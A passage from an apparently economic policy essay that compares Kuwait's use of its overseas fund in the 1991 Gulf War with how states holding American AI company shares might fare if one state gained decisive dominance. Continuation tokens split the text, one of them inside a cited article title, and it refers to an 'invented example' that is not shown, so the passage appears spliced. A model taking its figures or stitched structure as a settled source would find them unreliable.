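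The fund also helped pay for the war. The Heritage Foundation's *Keeping an Eye on the Allies*, written during the conflict, reports that Kuwait had paid the United States $5 billion and pledged another $13.5 billion. Al Majalla's *How Iraq's invasion of Kuwait dealt a lasting economic blow* says that the government used about $17 billion of its fund for the liberation, its citizens' needs and its own expenses in exile. That is less than the $18.5 billion paid and pledged to the United States alone, so Kuwait must have paid some of the bill in other ways, or one of the figures is wrong. Foreign contributions to the American war effort reached $53.7 billion by April 1992, according to *Foreign and Individual Contributions* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

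Kuwait's money did not deter Iraq from invading, and it probably did not decide whether the coalition would fight, since the United States also wanted to protect Saudi Arabia and the oil supply. But it helped determine who paid for the war, and it kept the Kuwaiti government functioning until it could return from exile.

### Whether the same conditions would hold

Kuwait could use its wealth because most of it was outside Iraq's reach, other countries were willing and able to fight, and Kuwait could buy weapons. GAO's *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (1991) reports that 36 countries sent forces or support units. Kuwaiti pilots flew missions in American-made aircraft, and Kuwait had already ordered 40 American F/A-18 fighters, which arrived after the war.

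These conditions could hold again if a third country attacked a middle power and the United States sided with the middle power. South Korea could sell American AI shares in a war with the North and spend the money on weapons or its allies' costs. But the money would probably be less persuasive than Kuwait's. Kuwait's $18.5 billion was about 0.3% of American output in 1991, while the country's entire annual dividend in the invented example is 0.2% of the leading state's output.

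Money from the shares would mostly fail to make up for lost power if the threat came from the leading state and it had what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the whole world. The shares would be in that state's own companies and under its law, so it could seize them, as Iraq could have seized Kuwait's savings if they had been held in Baghdad. Dividends already spent or moved elsewhere would be safer. Other countries might sympathise, but few would join a coalition that was certain to lose. They might still sell weapons, but only the leading state would have the best ones.

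Even in 1990, stronger states decided who could use Kuwait's money. The freeze on its assets protected Kuwait because Washington and London recognised the exiled government. *Executive Order 12771* (Bush, 1991) lifted the freeze the following July, after the government had returned. A dominant state could use the same law to give a country's shares to a faction it preferred.

A government that takes this danger seriously would have to sell some of its AI shares before one state became dominant. It could spend the money on air defences, power stations, stockpiles or domestic computing capacity, all of which take years to build. Selling in an emergency is harder. In February 1991, The Christian Science Monitor's *Kuwaitis Plan Rebuilding* reported bankers' fears that Kuwait would hurt the companies it partly owned if it sold its holdings too fast. The same newspaper's *Kuwait Promises Work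 for Britain* gave early estimates of $50 billion to $100 billion for rebuilding the country, or as much as everything it had invested. Kuwait could at least sell shares in many companies and countries. A fund with most of its money in a few American AI companies might have to sell while other governments were trying to sell too.
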